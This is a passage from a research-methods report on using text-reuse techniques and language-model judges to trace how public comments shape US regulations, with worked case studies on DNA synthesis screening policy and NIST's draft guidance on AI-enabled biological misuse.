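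A judge's answers depend heavily on how the researcher phrases the question. Spangher and colleagues tested a judge on 274 cases with known answers, and at first it was right 67% of the time. It repeatedly rejected true matches in which the agency had disagreed with the commenter. After they added to the instructions that a reply can address a comment by opposing it, agreement with the known answers rose to 96%.

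Judges have more difficulty identifying which side a comment is on. In another part of the project, a model labelled pairs of claims as the same, related, different or opposing. Four other models confirmed its "opposing" labels only 18 to 33% of the time, and most often labelled those pairs as related instead. When two judges both assigned a direction, they agreed 71 to 84% of the time. This much error is worrying for research on influence, because letters for and against a rule often use the same words.

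### Thresholds and chance matches

Except for a judge that answers yes or no, every technique produces a score, and the researcher has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a match. Precision (the share of flagged matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that the method flags) help with this choice. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

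To measure both, someone has to read a sample and judge which matches are real. Wilkerson and colleagues had three people read 3,400 aligned passages, and the readers agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a passage contained a shared policy idea. At the threshold the researchers chose, the method caught 97.3% of the real matches in the sample (recall), and 65% of the passages it flagged were real matches (precision). Most of the false alarms were boilerplate that the earlier filter had missed.

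The 97.3% recall figure applies only to copied text, because the sample came from the higher-scoring half of the pairs that had already passed the ten-word filter. If one bill had borrowed an idea from another and expressed it in new words, the pair never entered the sample and could not count as a miss. The share of borrowed ideas that the method found is therefore unknown.

Thresholds do not transfer easily from one study to another. The health-reform researchers scored individual characters, with 2 points for each match, and set their threshold at 1,046. A perfect copy must be at least 523 characters long, perhaps 80 or 90 words, to reach it. The invented provision has 62 characters including spaces, so an exact copy would score only 124. Linder and colleagues scored whole words and found that matches above 100 points were reliable. A passage needs at least 34 matching words to score that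 high, and many recommendations in comments on AI policy are shorter.

A researcher therefore has to label some pairs from the documents being studied and test several thresholds on them. The right threshold depends on how the matches will be used. A low one only wastes some time if people will read every match, but if the number of matches is itself the result, each false match inflates it.

Even a carefully chosen threshold lets through some chance matches, because people who write about the same subject use the same words. Analysts can estimate how many by running the same search on documents that could not plausibly have influenced the text. For an American provision on DNA screening, these might be letters that organisations sent to another government about its own screening rules. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 pairs in the main search pass the threshold, as do 90 of every 1,000 pairs in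 the comparison group. Common vocabulary could then account for all but about 30 of the 120 matches.

Linder and colleagues tested whether alignment scores could predict which bills a national association of state legislatures had listed under the same topic. On a scale that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, random guessing scored 0.06, comparing only which words the bills used scored 0.15, and alignment scored 0.17. Shared vocabulary therefore accounted for most of the improvement over guessing. However, the test was about whether two bills had the same subject, and word order probably matters more when the question is whether one text copied another.

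A chance baseline can also overturn a finding. Spangher and colleagues compared comments written by language models with those of real people, and an early version of their work suggested that the models reproduced trade unions' claims two to four times as often as the unions' share of comments would predict. When they shuffled the labels at random, so that any claim in a docket might count as a union's, the ratio was still 2.75, because unions mostly comment on small dockets, where any given claim is more likely to be matched. After they corrected for this, no group was over- or under-represented by more than a few percent when they pooled all the models.

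### DOCKET

DOCKET is the largest attempt so far to connect public comments with the rules they address. It covers 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026 and contains 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules. Spangher and colleagues collected them from the government's central comment website and 15 systems that individual agencies run.

The total is a somewhat misleading measure of the evidence about influence. More than 30 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the researchers had not yet run the full matching process on these or on comments from four other agencies with separate systems. The matches come from the central website, where about 8.3 million of 11.7 million comments had machine-readable text. Many of the others were scans or consisted only of attachments.

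The pipeline follows the steps above and uses language models for much of the work. One model extracted about 676,000 provisions from the proposed and final rules, limited to wording that requires, permits or forbids something and leaving out the agency's explanations. After MinHash had grouped the form letters, another model extracted 13.6 million claims from the comments and, from the final rules, about 94,000 agency replies to comments.

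Matching then took place in three stages. First, embeddings retrieved likely pairs, such as the 500 claims closest to each agency reply. Next, a second model, a cross-encoder, processed the two passages in each pair together and scored the pair. Finally, a language model judged every pair that scored above a low threshold. The cross-encoder was slower than comparing embeddings but more accurate. On a measure that averages precision and recall, it reached 0.69, against 0.49 for embeddings alone. Its results varied widely, from 0.73 or more for aviation and workplace-safety rules to below 0.1 for the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Energy, where there were very few confirmed matches to test it on.

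The best check on the pipeline used the FCC's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality. The agency had, unusually, cited individual comments by number, so an earlier researcher could recover about 1,200 links between comments and the agency's replies. The pipeline found 88% of them. It also proposed about nine times as many further links, which the citations could neither confirm nor rule out. In a separate test, a stronger language model gave the same answer as the judge on 92.9% of 1,000 pairs, though the two models may make the same mistakes.

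The paper's main text says that people checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found 95% of them correct, but the appendix describes a smaller check. One person checked at most ten labels per step, with the model's answer visible, and accepted 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. Someone who has already seen an answer may be inclined to accept it, so this is weaker evidence than a blind test with the same result.

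#### How often agencies used commenters' words

To measure uptake, Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs in which the pipeline had linked a claim to a provision of a final rule. In 800 pairs the agency had modified a provision of the proposed rule, and in 200 it had added a new one. A language model labelled a pair "direct uptake" if the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that the proposed rule had lacked. It labelled a pair "responsive" if the agency had dealt with the same concern in its own words.

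| Label | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake | 10.8% | 26.0% |
| Responsive | 11.8% | 32.0% |
| Same topic only, or agency rejected the suggestion | 77.4% | 42.0% |

These are percentages of pairs that the pipeline had already matched. They do not mean that 11% or 26% of commenters got their wording into a rule, because most comments never match a changed provision. The 26% figure for added provisions is also based on only 200 pairs, so with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 32%.

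The labels for direct uptake had a better human check than the rest of the pipeline. A reviewer read 70 cases without seeing the labels. The model had labeled 51 of them direct uptake, and the reviewer confirmed 80% of those. The other 19 were decoys with different labels, but the reviewer found borrowed language in most of them too, so the model may have missed some real uptake. However, the researchers had highlighted the words each comment shared with the rule, which could have made borrowing look more likely than it was.

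The uptake labels match agencies' own replies fairly well. When an agency had said it agreed with a comment, the model found direct uptake 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when the agency had disagreed. Language models produced both the uptake labels and the agreement labels, but such a large gap would be surprising if the uptake labels were mostly noise.

The higher figure for added provisions may be unreliable for two reasons. A new provision has no earlier version to compare, so the model was given only the comment and the final text and was less likely to detect that a phrase came from elsewhere in the draft. Some provisions labeled "added" also may not be new, because the pipeline can fail to match a provision with its counterpart in the draft if the agency moved or renumbered it. When the researchers had a model review the links between proposed and final provisions, it changed the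 label on about 20% of the pairs. They did not compare either uptake figure with a baseline of chance matches.

One of their strongest examples of direct uptake illustrates the difficulty. The aviation authority proposed a restricted area of airspace, and the final rule limited its use to 36 days a year. A commenter had mentioned the same number, but only to argue that the area would be active so rarely that a temporary flight restriction would make more sense. The agency created the restricted area anyway. The figure may not have been the commenter's own either, since the commenter was describing how often the area would be in use and presumably got the number from another source.

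#### What DOCKET leaves out

The pipeline extracts only requirements, permissions and prohibitions, so it misses comments that changed an agency's reasoning or its reading of the science. It also excludes comments that the public can get only through freedom-of-information requests, which tend to involve national security or confidential business information, both common in biosecurity. A model classified commenters into groups such as industry or individuals based on their letters, and nobody checked their identities against other sources.

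Coverage is especially thin for the agencies that write AI biosecurity policy. NIST has 28 dockets and about 72,000 comments in the dataset, but only 43% of the comments had usable text, the lowest share of any agency that received comments. The National Institutes of Health has 18 comments, and the pipeline linked none of them to a provision of a final rule. OSTP, which wrote the 2024 screening framework, is not among the 44 agencies. The uptake analysis also covers only final rules, which excludes voluntary guidance such as NIST's AI 800-1. The percentages for American rulemaking as a whole are therefore no substitute for comparing NIST's drafts directly with the comments it received.

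## What shared wording proves about influence

A stakeholder's letter can share wording with a policy without having changed anything in it. NSTM-6, the American screening policy of November 2026, requires DNA suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. If a biosecurity group had written to officials a year earlier, asking them to make suppliers keep records "for at least eight years", software would easily find the match, even if the letter had no effect on the policy. Matches of this kind do occur. Spangher and colleagues found commenters' phrasing in 11% of the modified and 26% of the added provisions that they had already paired with comments.

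### Rival explanations of a match

The wording in both the letter and the policy may come from an older document. In this example it probably would, because the US health department's 2010 screening guidance had already recommended keeping records for eight years. A researcher can search old guidance, industry protocols and think-tank reports for the earliest use of the wording. The researcher can then compare details, much as scholars use copying errors to work out which medieval manuscript was copied from which. Suppose the group had extended the 2010 recommendation to cover orders a supplier refused. If NSTM-6 contained the same change, officials would more likely have worked from the letter than from the 2010 guidance.

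A researcher can learn from an older source who first wrote the words, but the letter may still have influenced the policy. Officials could have dropped the eight-year rule from a draft, then restored it after they read the letter and remembered why it was there. A draft without the rule, dated shortly before the letter arrived, would support that account.

Commenters also copy the government. Officials talk about their plans at conferences and in meetings, and some outsiders read unpublished drafts, as Bryce Nickels did with the gain-of-function policy. A group that knows what is coming can ask for it in the same words and later tell its members that it won. Its letter would predate the published policy but not the private draft. The group's older publications are a good way to check where the wording came from. If the group had already used the phrase for years, it did not learn it from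 the draft. But if it first used the phrase a week after a briefing, the phrase may well have come from there.

Agencies also copy each other. Nou's *Regulatory Diffusion* analysed two decades of rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The share of reused text rose from less than 3% in 2000 to more than 10% in 2020. In one case, 21 agencies adopted most of the Education Department's rules on sex discrimination, two decades after that department issued them. Anyone who had quoted those rules in a comment to one of the 21 agencies would have matched the final text almost exactly. Researchers should therefore search other agencies' rules as well as the comments. They should also read the agency's own explanation, because some agencies disclose their borrowing. When the Commerce Department proposed new export rules in 2015, it said it was importing definitions from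 the State Department's rules to make the two sets consistent.

Borrowing can also carry a stakeholder's influence from one text to another. In 2010 an advisory council urged federal agencies to stop using the term "inherently religious" for activities their grants could not fund, because the term was confusing. President Obama used "explicitly religious activities" in an order that year, and nine large agencies changed their rules to match six years later. A researcher who looked for the origin of the change only in those agencies' 2016 comments would have missed the council's role. Similarly, a group that shaped the health department's screening guidance may have shaped every later policy that borrowed from it.

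Some matches occur because a phrase is the normal way to express an idea. Once someone has settled on a minimum of eight years, there are few alternatives to "at least eight years". To check for this, a researcher can count how often the phrase appears in unrelated documents, or ask several specialists to write the same requirement without seeing the original. If half the specialists produce the same phrase, the match is almost no evidence of influence.

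The hardest explanation to rule out is that officials wanted the provision anyway. Agencies revise their proposals a great deal whether or not anyone asks them to. The title of Leahey's paper, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, indicates how much. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) followed 12,243 proposed obligations through 29 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, but it also revised 51.5% of the rest. When obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. A change that follows a comment is therefore weak evidence that the comment had influence.

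Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, raises the possibility that agencies "over-propose", demanding more than they want so that they can appear responsive when they scale back. For example, officials who wanted eight years from the start could propose twelve, then agree to a group's request for eight. An internal memo written before the proposal and containing the lower number would reveal this.

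A supportive letter can influence policy even if the officials who receive it already favour the provision. For example, another department might object to the eight-year rule and give way after the officials show it the letter, in which case the letter saved the rule. To establish this, a researcher would need internal records showing that the department objected, then saw the letter, and then changed its mind.

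### The protein designers' pledge and the screening framework

Two texts from the spring of 2024 could easily mislead a researcher about the direction of influence. On 8 March, more than 90 researchers published commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design, including a promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that do biosecurity screening, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). Seven weeks later, OSTP released its screening framework, which made the same practice a condition of federal research funding.

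DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024) quotes the scientists' commitment to "obtain DNA synthesis services only from providers that demonstrate adherence to industry-standard" screening practices. OSTP announced that recipients of federal research funds would have to "procure synthetic nucleic acids only from providers that implement these best practices". Each quoted passage has twelve words, counting "industry-standard" as one, and therefore ten word triples. They share only the phrase "only from providers that", which contains two triples, so their Jaccard score is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11. Their alignment score is 12 out of a possible 36. The wording is not very similar, but the idea is nearly the same, and someone who knew only the two dates might conclude that the White House had turned the scientists' promise into a rule.

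The earlier documents make that very unlikely:

| Date | Text | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | Voluntary screening by sellers |
| 2023 | Revised health department guidance | Voluntary screening by sellers |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | A screening framework, with compliance as a condition of federal research money |
| 8 March 2024 | Protein designers' commitments | Signatories to buy only from sellers that screen |
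| 29 April 2024 | OSTP framework | Federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that follow set practices |

President Biden ordered the funding condition more than four months before the designers published their commitments, so the designers cannot have given OSTP the idea, though the order might have given it to them. The commitments grew out of discussions during and after a summit in October 2023, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The summit's host, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, knew about the order, since its *Results from our summit on responsible AI* quotes the White House's summary of it.

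The designers may also have drawn on the DNA industry. In the same account of the summit, the institute mentions that it was talking to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members had been screening orders for years. The phrase "industry-standard" also suggests that the designers had suppliers' existing practice in mind. OSTP described the six actions it expected of suppliers as consistent with the health department's 2023 guidance and the executive order. Biosynthesis, a DNA supplier, reproduces that passage on its website. Each text therefore has a more likely source than the other text.

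The framework's content supports the same conclusion. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers have to screen sequences and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their information and attest that they comply. The designers' commitment on buying DNA leaves all such details to industry practice. The commitment and the framework also differ in scope. The signatories came from more than 20 countries and made their promise regardless of who paid for the DNA, whereas the framework applied only to federally funded research but also covered benchtop synthesizers. A detail that appeared in both the commitments and the framework, but not in the order or the older guidance, would be a reason to reconsider.

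Later changes to both texts can also mislead a researcher. By the institute's count in *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, over 170 research leaders signed during 2024, so some may have signed after the framework came out, too late to put pressure on its drafters. OSTP invited feedback by email when it released the framework and revised the text that September, so anyone comparing the two documents needs the April version of the framework.

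The pledge may still have helped the framework without leaving shared wording. Protein designers are customers of the DNA industry, and officials who feared resistance from laboratories could have cited the pledge to reassure colleagues. An OSTP email citing it for that purpose before 29 April would be good evidence. Notes from the October summit could test whether influence ran the other way. If the designers had drafted their commitment before Biden signed the order, the order did not inspire it.

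### What studies of federal rules have found

*What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* points out that agencies sometimes name the letters that influenced them when they explain a final rule. These citations seem to remove the need to guess from shared wording, but a cited comment may not have changed the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they ended up rejecting, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will survive in court while keeping control of the policy. The remaining third of citations are worth investigating, but agencies may have already planned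 some of those changes.

Shapiro found more frequent changes in a smaller set of 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies made changes on 42% of the 708 issues that commenters raised. The rate was 54% for requests for clearer language, 38% for requests for substantive changes, and only 14% for comments about the law. Agencies were no more likely to make a change when several commenters raised the same issue. Shapiro's 42% and Love's one-third measure different things, because Shapiro counted issues in 12 rules and Love counted citations across hundreds.

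The evidence on who benefits is also mixed. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others, but later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee found that they did. According to Fan and Yao, one of these later studies concluded that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. That result comes from binding rules, and lobbying over guidance is harder to measure because agencies do not have to publish a draft.

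Desmarais, Hird and Costa (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, traced scientific evidence instead of policy wording. They examined how the research cited in the EPA's analysis of the effects of a major air pollution rule changed after public comment. They compared the text of the comments with the text of that research to estimate which commenters had influenced the citations, and found the strongest effect for members of Congress and industry groups. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence of influence than a match between comments and the final rule alone. Still, EPA staff could have found the new research themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that many groups often push for the same change.

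Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found a different pattern at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. From 2010 to 2022, the commission was no more likely to cite comments from powerful members of Congress, such as committee chairs, and responded more to higher-quality comments. The two results may not conflict, because Kinnard measured citations, and an agency can cite a well-argued letter without adopting its proposals.

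#### Who is behind a matching letter

A request looks more credible when a company and a non-profit make it separately. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested how independent such requests are. They combined comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' charitable foundations. If a company's foundation had given money to a non-profit in the previous year, the non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comment also tended to resemble the company's in content more than other comments on that rule did. When recent recipients also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment.

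Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. Non-profits may have changed what they wrote in return for money, or companies may have funded non-profits that already agreed with them and could then afford to comment. The pattern holds when they compare the same company and non-profit at different times, so a general similarity in outlook can't explain it. But a company could still have timed its donations for moments when its interests coincided with the non-profit's. It is also unclear how much the rules changed, because the study measured the agencies' discussion and whether they cited the company. Love's findings suggest that agencies can give a comment plenty of attention without acting on it.

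Analysts of AI biosecurity policy should check who funds whom before counting letters from an AI company and a think tank as independent requests. The organization named on a letter may also be representing someone else. Spangher and colleagues found that all 60 groups of law-firm comments in their benchmark were on behalf of clients, 54 of them in industry.

#### Evidence in comments about AI

Tran and colleagues' study is the closest to AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related dockets at ten agencies, including 146 that they had to request under FOIA. Removing short comments, mass-campaign letters and supplementary attachments left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

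In one study, comments from universities, civil society, trade associations and government bodies had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with technical evidence, though companies can also lobby in private. The study does not show whether any of the evidence changed a policy. Many of the dockets had not led to a regulation, so the researchers had no outcome to test.

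Their data do suggest another way to check a match. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, and just 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all such citations. If a policy cited an obscure report that only its publisher had mentioned in a comment, this would be better evidence that officials had used the comment than a shared phrase like "at least eight years". Officials could still have known about the report already, so a researcher would want to check whether they had cited it before.

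### Influence without shared wording

Failing to find shared wording is weak evidence against influence, because officials can accept an argument and write the provision in their own words. They may also delete a provision, such as a reporting duty that a DNA seller opposed, in which case searching the final policy for phrases from the seller's letter would find nothing.

Software can also be unreliable for telling whether a change in wording matters. Fan and Yao used a text-similarity program to separate editorial changes from substantive ones, then had two people classify the same provisions without seeing the program's results. The program did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of change.

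In other cases the relevant words are in a document the researcher did not search. A company may leave the detailed argument to its trade association. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal and government sources more often than individual businesses did, and suggest that the two divide the work. The company's letter might then share no wording with the final text even though the association's letter does. Sometimes there are no letters to search because the agency skipped the public comment period. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies continue to do this by claiming "good cause" and through other exceptions. Lobbyists can still phone or visit the officials in those cases.

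A lack of shared wording is strong evidence against a claim of influence only if the claim predicts shared wording. If a lobbyist says that officials pasted a paragraph from their group's letter into the policy, but the two documents share no phrases, the claim is false. Comparing the letter with the policy hardly tests a claim that a meeting persuaded officials to lower a threshold.

### Sorting the AI Action Plan comments by theme

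Several groups have sorted the 10,068 published responses about the AI Action Plan into themes. Two did so before the plan appeared. In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort responses into six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate", and read 45 responses closely. Two later studies compared the responses with the finished plan. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, looked at 755 responses from organisations. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic.

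| Study | How it sorted the responses | Compared with the plan? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 20 topics | No | Regulation, infrastructure and data were the most common topics |
| Carvão and colleagues | Six worldviews | No | Industry stressed innovation and competition; civil society stressed rights and accountability |
| IAPP | Common themes | Yes | The plan took up education, energy and public-private cooperation, but not copyright, privacy law or guardrails for high-risk uses |
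| Karakanta and colleagues | Topics and word frequencies | Yes | The plan mostly reflected private-sector concerns |

The studies by IFP and by Carvão and colleagues can show what people asked for, but they predate the plan, so they could not measure influence on it. The other two studies can show that the plan dealt with some groups' concerns more than others'. According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals raised copyright, yet the plan does not mention it, so numbers alone were not enough to get a subject into the text.

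The plan may overlap with business responses because both addressed the same presidential goal, rather than because of lobbying. In January 2025 President Trump made American dominance in AI the official goal, and the government then asked for ideas to achieve it. Companies therefore had good reason to write about infrastructure, security and competition, and officials might have written a plan about those subjects even without the responses. In one of IAPP's examples, many organisations asked for better AI education and the plan included it, but the plan also cites two of Trump's earlier executive orders on education and training.

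A researcher could test this explanation by adding older documents to the comparison. If the plan is no closer to the companies' responses than the January order and the administration's earlier statements were, there is no shift for lobbying to explain. If it is much closer, the subjects where the gap narrowed most would be the best ones to investigate.

Themes are also too broad to show whether a group got what it wanted. A request for stricter DNA screening and a request to abolish it are both about biosecurity, so a topic model could assign them to the same theme. Stakeholder categories can be just as broad. Carvão and colleagues counted all trade associations as civil society, along with universities and non-profits. Under that rule, the DNA sellers' consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, academic protein designers and NTI would all fall into one category, so the results cannot show which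 of them had more success on a biosecurity provision.

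## A worked comparison: public comments and NIST's draft guidance on biological misuse

NIST AI 800-1 is a good case for trying out these checks because both drafts and many of the comments are public. NIST took comments on the July 2024 draft until September and published the second draft in January 2025. Excluding endnotes, the text grew from 19 pages to 58, and 16 of those 58 pages are Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse.

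NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society but doesn't link any change to a commenter, so a researcher has to compare the comments with the drafts. Almost 40 pages of new material will resemble many requests, so some matches are likely to be coincidental. The results are also provisional because NIST could still drop or rewrite any of the new provisions, and its announcement of the second draft mentions no final version.

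### What the July draft already contained

In July, NIST named chemical and biological weapons among the main dangers. It told developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, to consult outside experts, and to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the help available elsewhere. It suggested keeping biological sequence data out of training material. It also recommended safe proxy tasks, which are harmless tests similar enough to the dangerous task to show what a model can do. Anyone who asked for these things in September was repeating what NIST had already proposed.

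The longest passage that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's September letter shares with the second draft is a false match, because the July draft already included it. The passage is Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large, general AI model that could seriously threaten security or public health. More than 100 consecutive words match, about three times as many as Linder and colleagues needed for a reliable match.

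The match would also mislead anyone who used it to infer which of the centre's requests NIST had accepted. The centre quoted the definition to argue that some biological AI models already meet it and that NIST should therefore say its guidance covers them, which NIST did not do.

### The Johns Hopkins letter, request by request

Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, dated 9 September 2024, makes four main requests and includes a recommendation about safe proxy tests in its detailed comments. The centre also commented on the second draft in March 2025, so its own view of the changes is on record.

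#### Biological AI models

The centre wanted NIST to state that the guidance applied to the largest biological AI models. It compared ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, with each clause of the definition. Its developers trained ESM3 on data from 2.78 billion proteins, and the largest version has 98 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which meets the definition's "tens of billions".

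NIST kept the definition in the second draft, so someone could still argue that ESM3 falls under the main guidance. But a footnote excludes chemical and biological AI models from the scope of Appendix D, and NIST leaves protein design models to "other measurement approaches".

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security next asked for a section on biological AI models, or at least for notes showing where the general advice did not suit them. Appendix D instead covers biological misuse of general models such as chatbots. In March, the centre welcomed the appendix but objected that the guidance was still "anchored" on the risks of large language models, and it made both requests again. The centre had a reason to stress what was missing because it wanted further changes, but the text of the guidance supports its complaint.

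The letter might still have helped persuade NIST to write an appendix about biology at all. However, NIST added a similar appendix on cyberattacks at the same time, which suggests a general decision to cover the most serious risks in more detail. The president also told NIST's AI Safety Institute, which wrote the guidance, to advise developers on testing for and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models, in a memorandum dated 24 October 2024. NIST cites the memorandum at the start of the second draft.

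Federal Register's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), NIST's RFI about the models that the centre wanted it to cover, was probably not a response to the centre's letter. NIST published it on 4 October, 25 days after the letter, but seems to have prepared it earlier. The docket number, which appears on Rosetta Commons' *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (2024), is 240920-0247. If the first six digits are a date, as they seem to be, NIST had the notice on file by 20 September, 11 days after the letter. An agency could hardly plan, write and clear several groups of technical questions in that time. NIST had more likely decided to deal with these models separately before the centre wrote, which would also explain why Appendix D leaves them out.

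#### High-consequence risks

The centre asked NIST to tell developers to put pandemic-level risks first. The risks it had in mind were bringing back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and creating new pathogens that could start a pandemic.

NIST did part of what the centre had asked. Appendix D's list of example threats starts with a known agent that could seed an epidemic or pandemic, and NIST notes that severity may matter particularly for agents that can spread. But the list also includes chemicals and agents that do not spread, and NIST does not tell developers to test for pandemic risks first. Extinct pathogens are missing, and the centre asked NIST again in March to add them.

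A text-reuse search would flag the phrase "high-consequence", which appears in both the letter and Appendix D but not in the main text of the July draft. But the phrase is common in biosecurity, and NIST cites a 2024 Department of Homeland Security report for the sentence that contains it. A researcher should check that report for the same emphasis before crediting the letter.

#### Accidents

The July draft covered only deliberate misuse, and the centre complained that NIST had buried the exclusion of accidents in a note. It asked NIST either to extend the guidance to accidents or to make the limit clear in the title and text and cover accidents in a separate document later.

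NIST kept the title and the exact wording of the sentence that excludes accidents, but moved that sentence from the endnotes to a footnote on the page that sets out the guidance's scope. This small change fits well with a response to the complaint, but it could also be routine formatting, since in the main text of the second draft NIST mostly puts explanations in footnotes and references in endnotes.

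Appendix D is hard to reconcile with the exclusion. In one sentence there, NIST suggests that developers may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. In March the centre quoted this sentence as the only one on the subject and asked for more. The sentence adds a point that was not in the July draft and that the centre had requested. But NIST cites the Homeland Security report for this sentence too, so the idea may have come from there.

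#### Safe proxy tests

The July draft weakens the evidence for what otherwise looks like the centre's clearest success, the recommendation of safe proxy tests. The centre recommended these tests for biological AI models, such as testing whether a model could design a harmless pathogen. In Appendix D, NIST recommends safe proxy tasks and gives harmless viruses as an example. The centre wrote in March that it very much appreciated the advice to replace dangerous laboratory tests with safer ones.

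Since NIST had already recommended safe proxy tasks in July, the letter could have prompted only the later additions. These include the virus example and a reminder that such tests must comply with research oversight rules, which the centre had also requested. Even these additions are weak evidence of influence, because an official applying the July advice to biology could easily have thought of harmless viruses and included the reminder without the letter.

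NIST says in Appendix D that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use proxies instead of making dangerous agents. The centre also wanted stronger guidance, and in March it asked NIST to recommend outright against tests that involve making such agents if they could spread.

#### Smaller requests

Minor requests can help reveal a commenter's influence because officials can grant them with little effort and few other people are likely to make them. The centre pointed out that the July draft's table of contents listed two sections as starting on page 1, but the second draft has the same mistake. The centre also asked NIST to cite a paper by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues on which biological capabilities to test first, but NIST did not cite it in Appendix D or in the section on threats where the centre had wanted it.

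The centre also asked NIST to add its pandemic priority wherever the July draft referred to "capabilities of concern". NIST removed that term from the glossary and from its recommended practices, so the requested addition no longer had a place in the text.

The July draft had a paragraph on how little anyone knew about evaluating safeguards, and the centre asked NIST to revise it to explain what was different about biological AI models. NIST instead revised it to say that users can often get around safeguards by rewording a harmful request, and the new paragraph does not mention biology. Someone who only counted changes could mistake this revision for a success for the centre. Officials may well have read the letter closely and rejected these points, but they clearly did not adopt its suggestions one after another.

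### Replies to the chemical and biological RFI

The RFI closed on 3 December 2024, six weeks before the second draft appeared. The drafters were still working on the text after the RFI closed. A web address in the endnotes contains the date 19 December 2024, and in Appendix D NIST cites its own evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, published that month. Other parts of Appendix D seem older, because the appendix still uses the July title of Appendix B, which NIST had since changed. The December replies could therefore have affected the text, but much of it was probably written by then.

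#### A company voice

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) overlaps a good deal with Appendix D. Although the RFI was about specialised models, the forum works on general-purpose AI and wrote mainly about how the two might interact. It called for:

- descriptions of specific threats, drawn up with people who have laboratory experience
- research on how language models could help at each stage, from design to release
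- uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI
- attention to marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists

All four have counterparts in Appendix D. However, the July draft already included threat profiles, outside experts and the idea of marginal risk, though not the term. Uplift studies were a more substantial addition. For these, NIST cites published work by OpenAI and RAND. It had already cited the RAND study in July, so it did not need the forum to learn about this kind of research. The forum also framed most of its points as calls for further research and did not ask NIST to write any of them into AI 800-1.

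The forum's main concern was that a chatbot might help someone use a specialised biological model, or might run one by itself. NIST lists specialised models in Appendix D among the tools that developers could give a general model during testing. In July it had already advised developers to allow for an attacker who combines a model with other tools. NIST had also found, in joint tests with its British counterpart, that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they had access to biology software. The forum's comment may have encouraged NIST to mention specialised models, but NIST already had good reasons to do so.

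#### Academic voices

EBRC, the engineering-biology consortium, answered the RFI on the same day with *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). In March 2025, it commented on the second draft in its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), supporting the addition of Appendix D. It also urged NIST to work with scientists to better describe the risks of specialised chemical and biological design tools and to develop safeguards that protect innovation.

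EBRC's support for the appendix does not show that it had asked for it. A request made in March cannot have affected a draft published in January, but it could affect a later version. If NIST adds a section on specialised tools, both EBRC and Johns Hopkins will be able to point to a matching request from the same month.

Rosetta Commons, a consortium of scientists who develop and use protein-design software, also replied to the RFI. Appendix D does not cover protein-design models, which some protein designers may welcome. The July draft had no guidance for such specialised models either, so nobody needed to lobby for the omission. To attribute the omission to protein designers' influence, a researcher would need evidence that NIST had planned to cover their models and then changed its mind.

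#### Wording that went the other way

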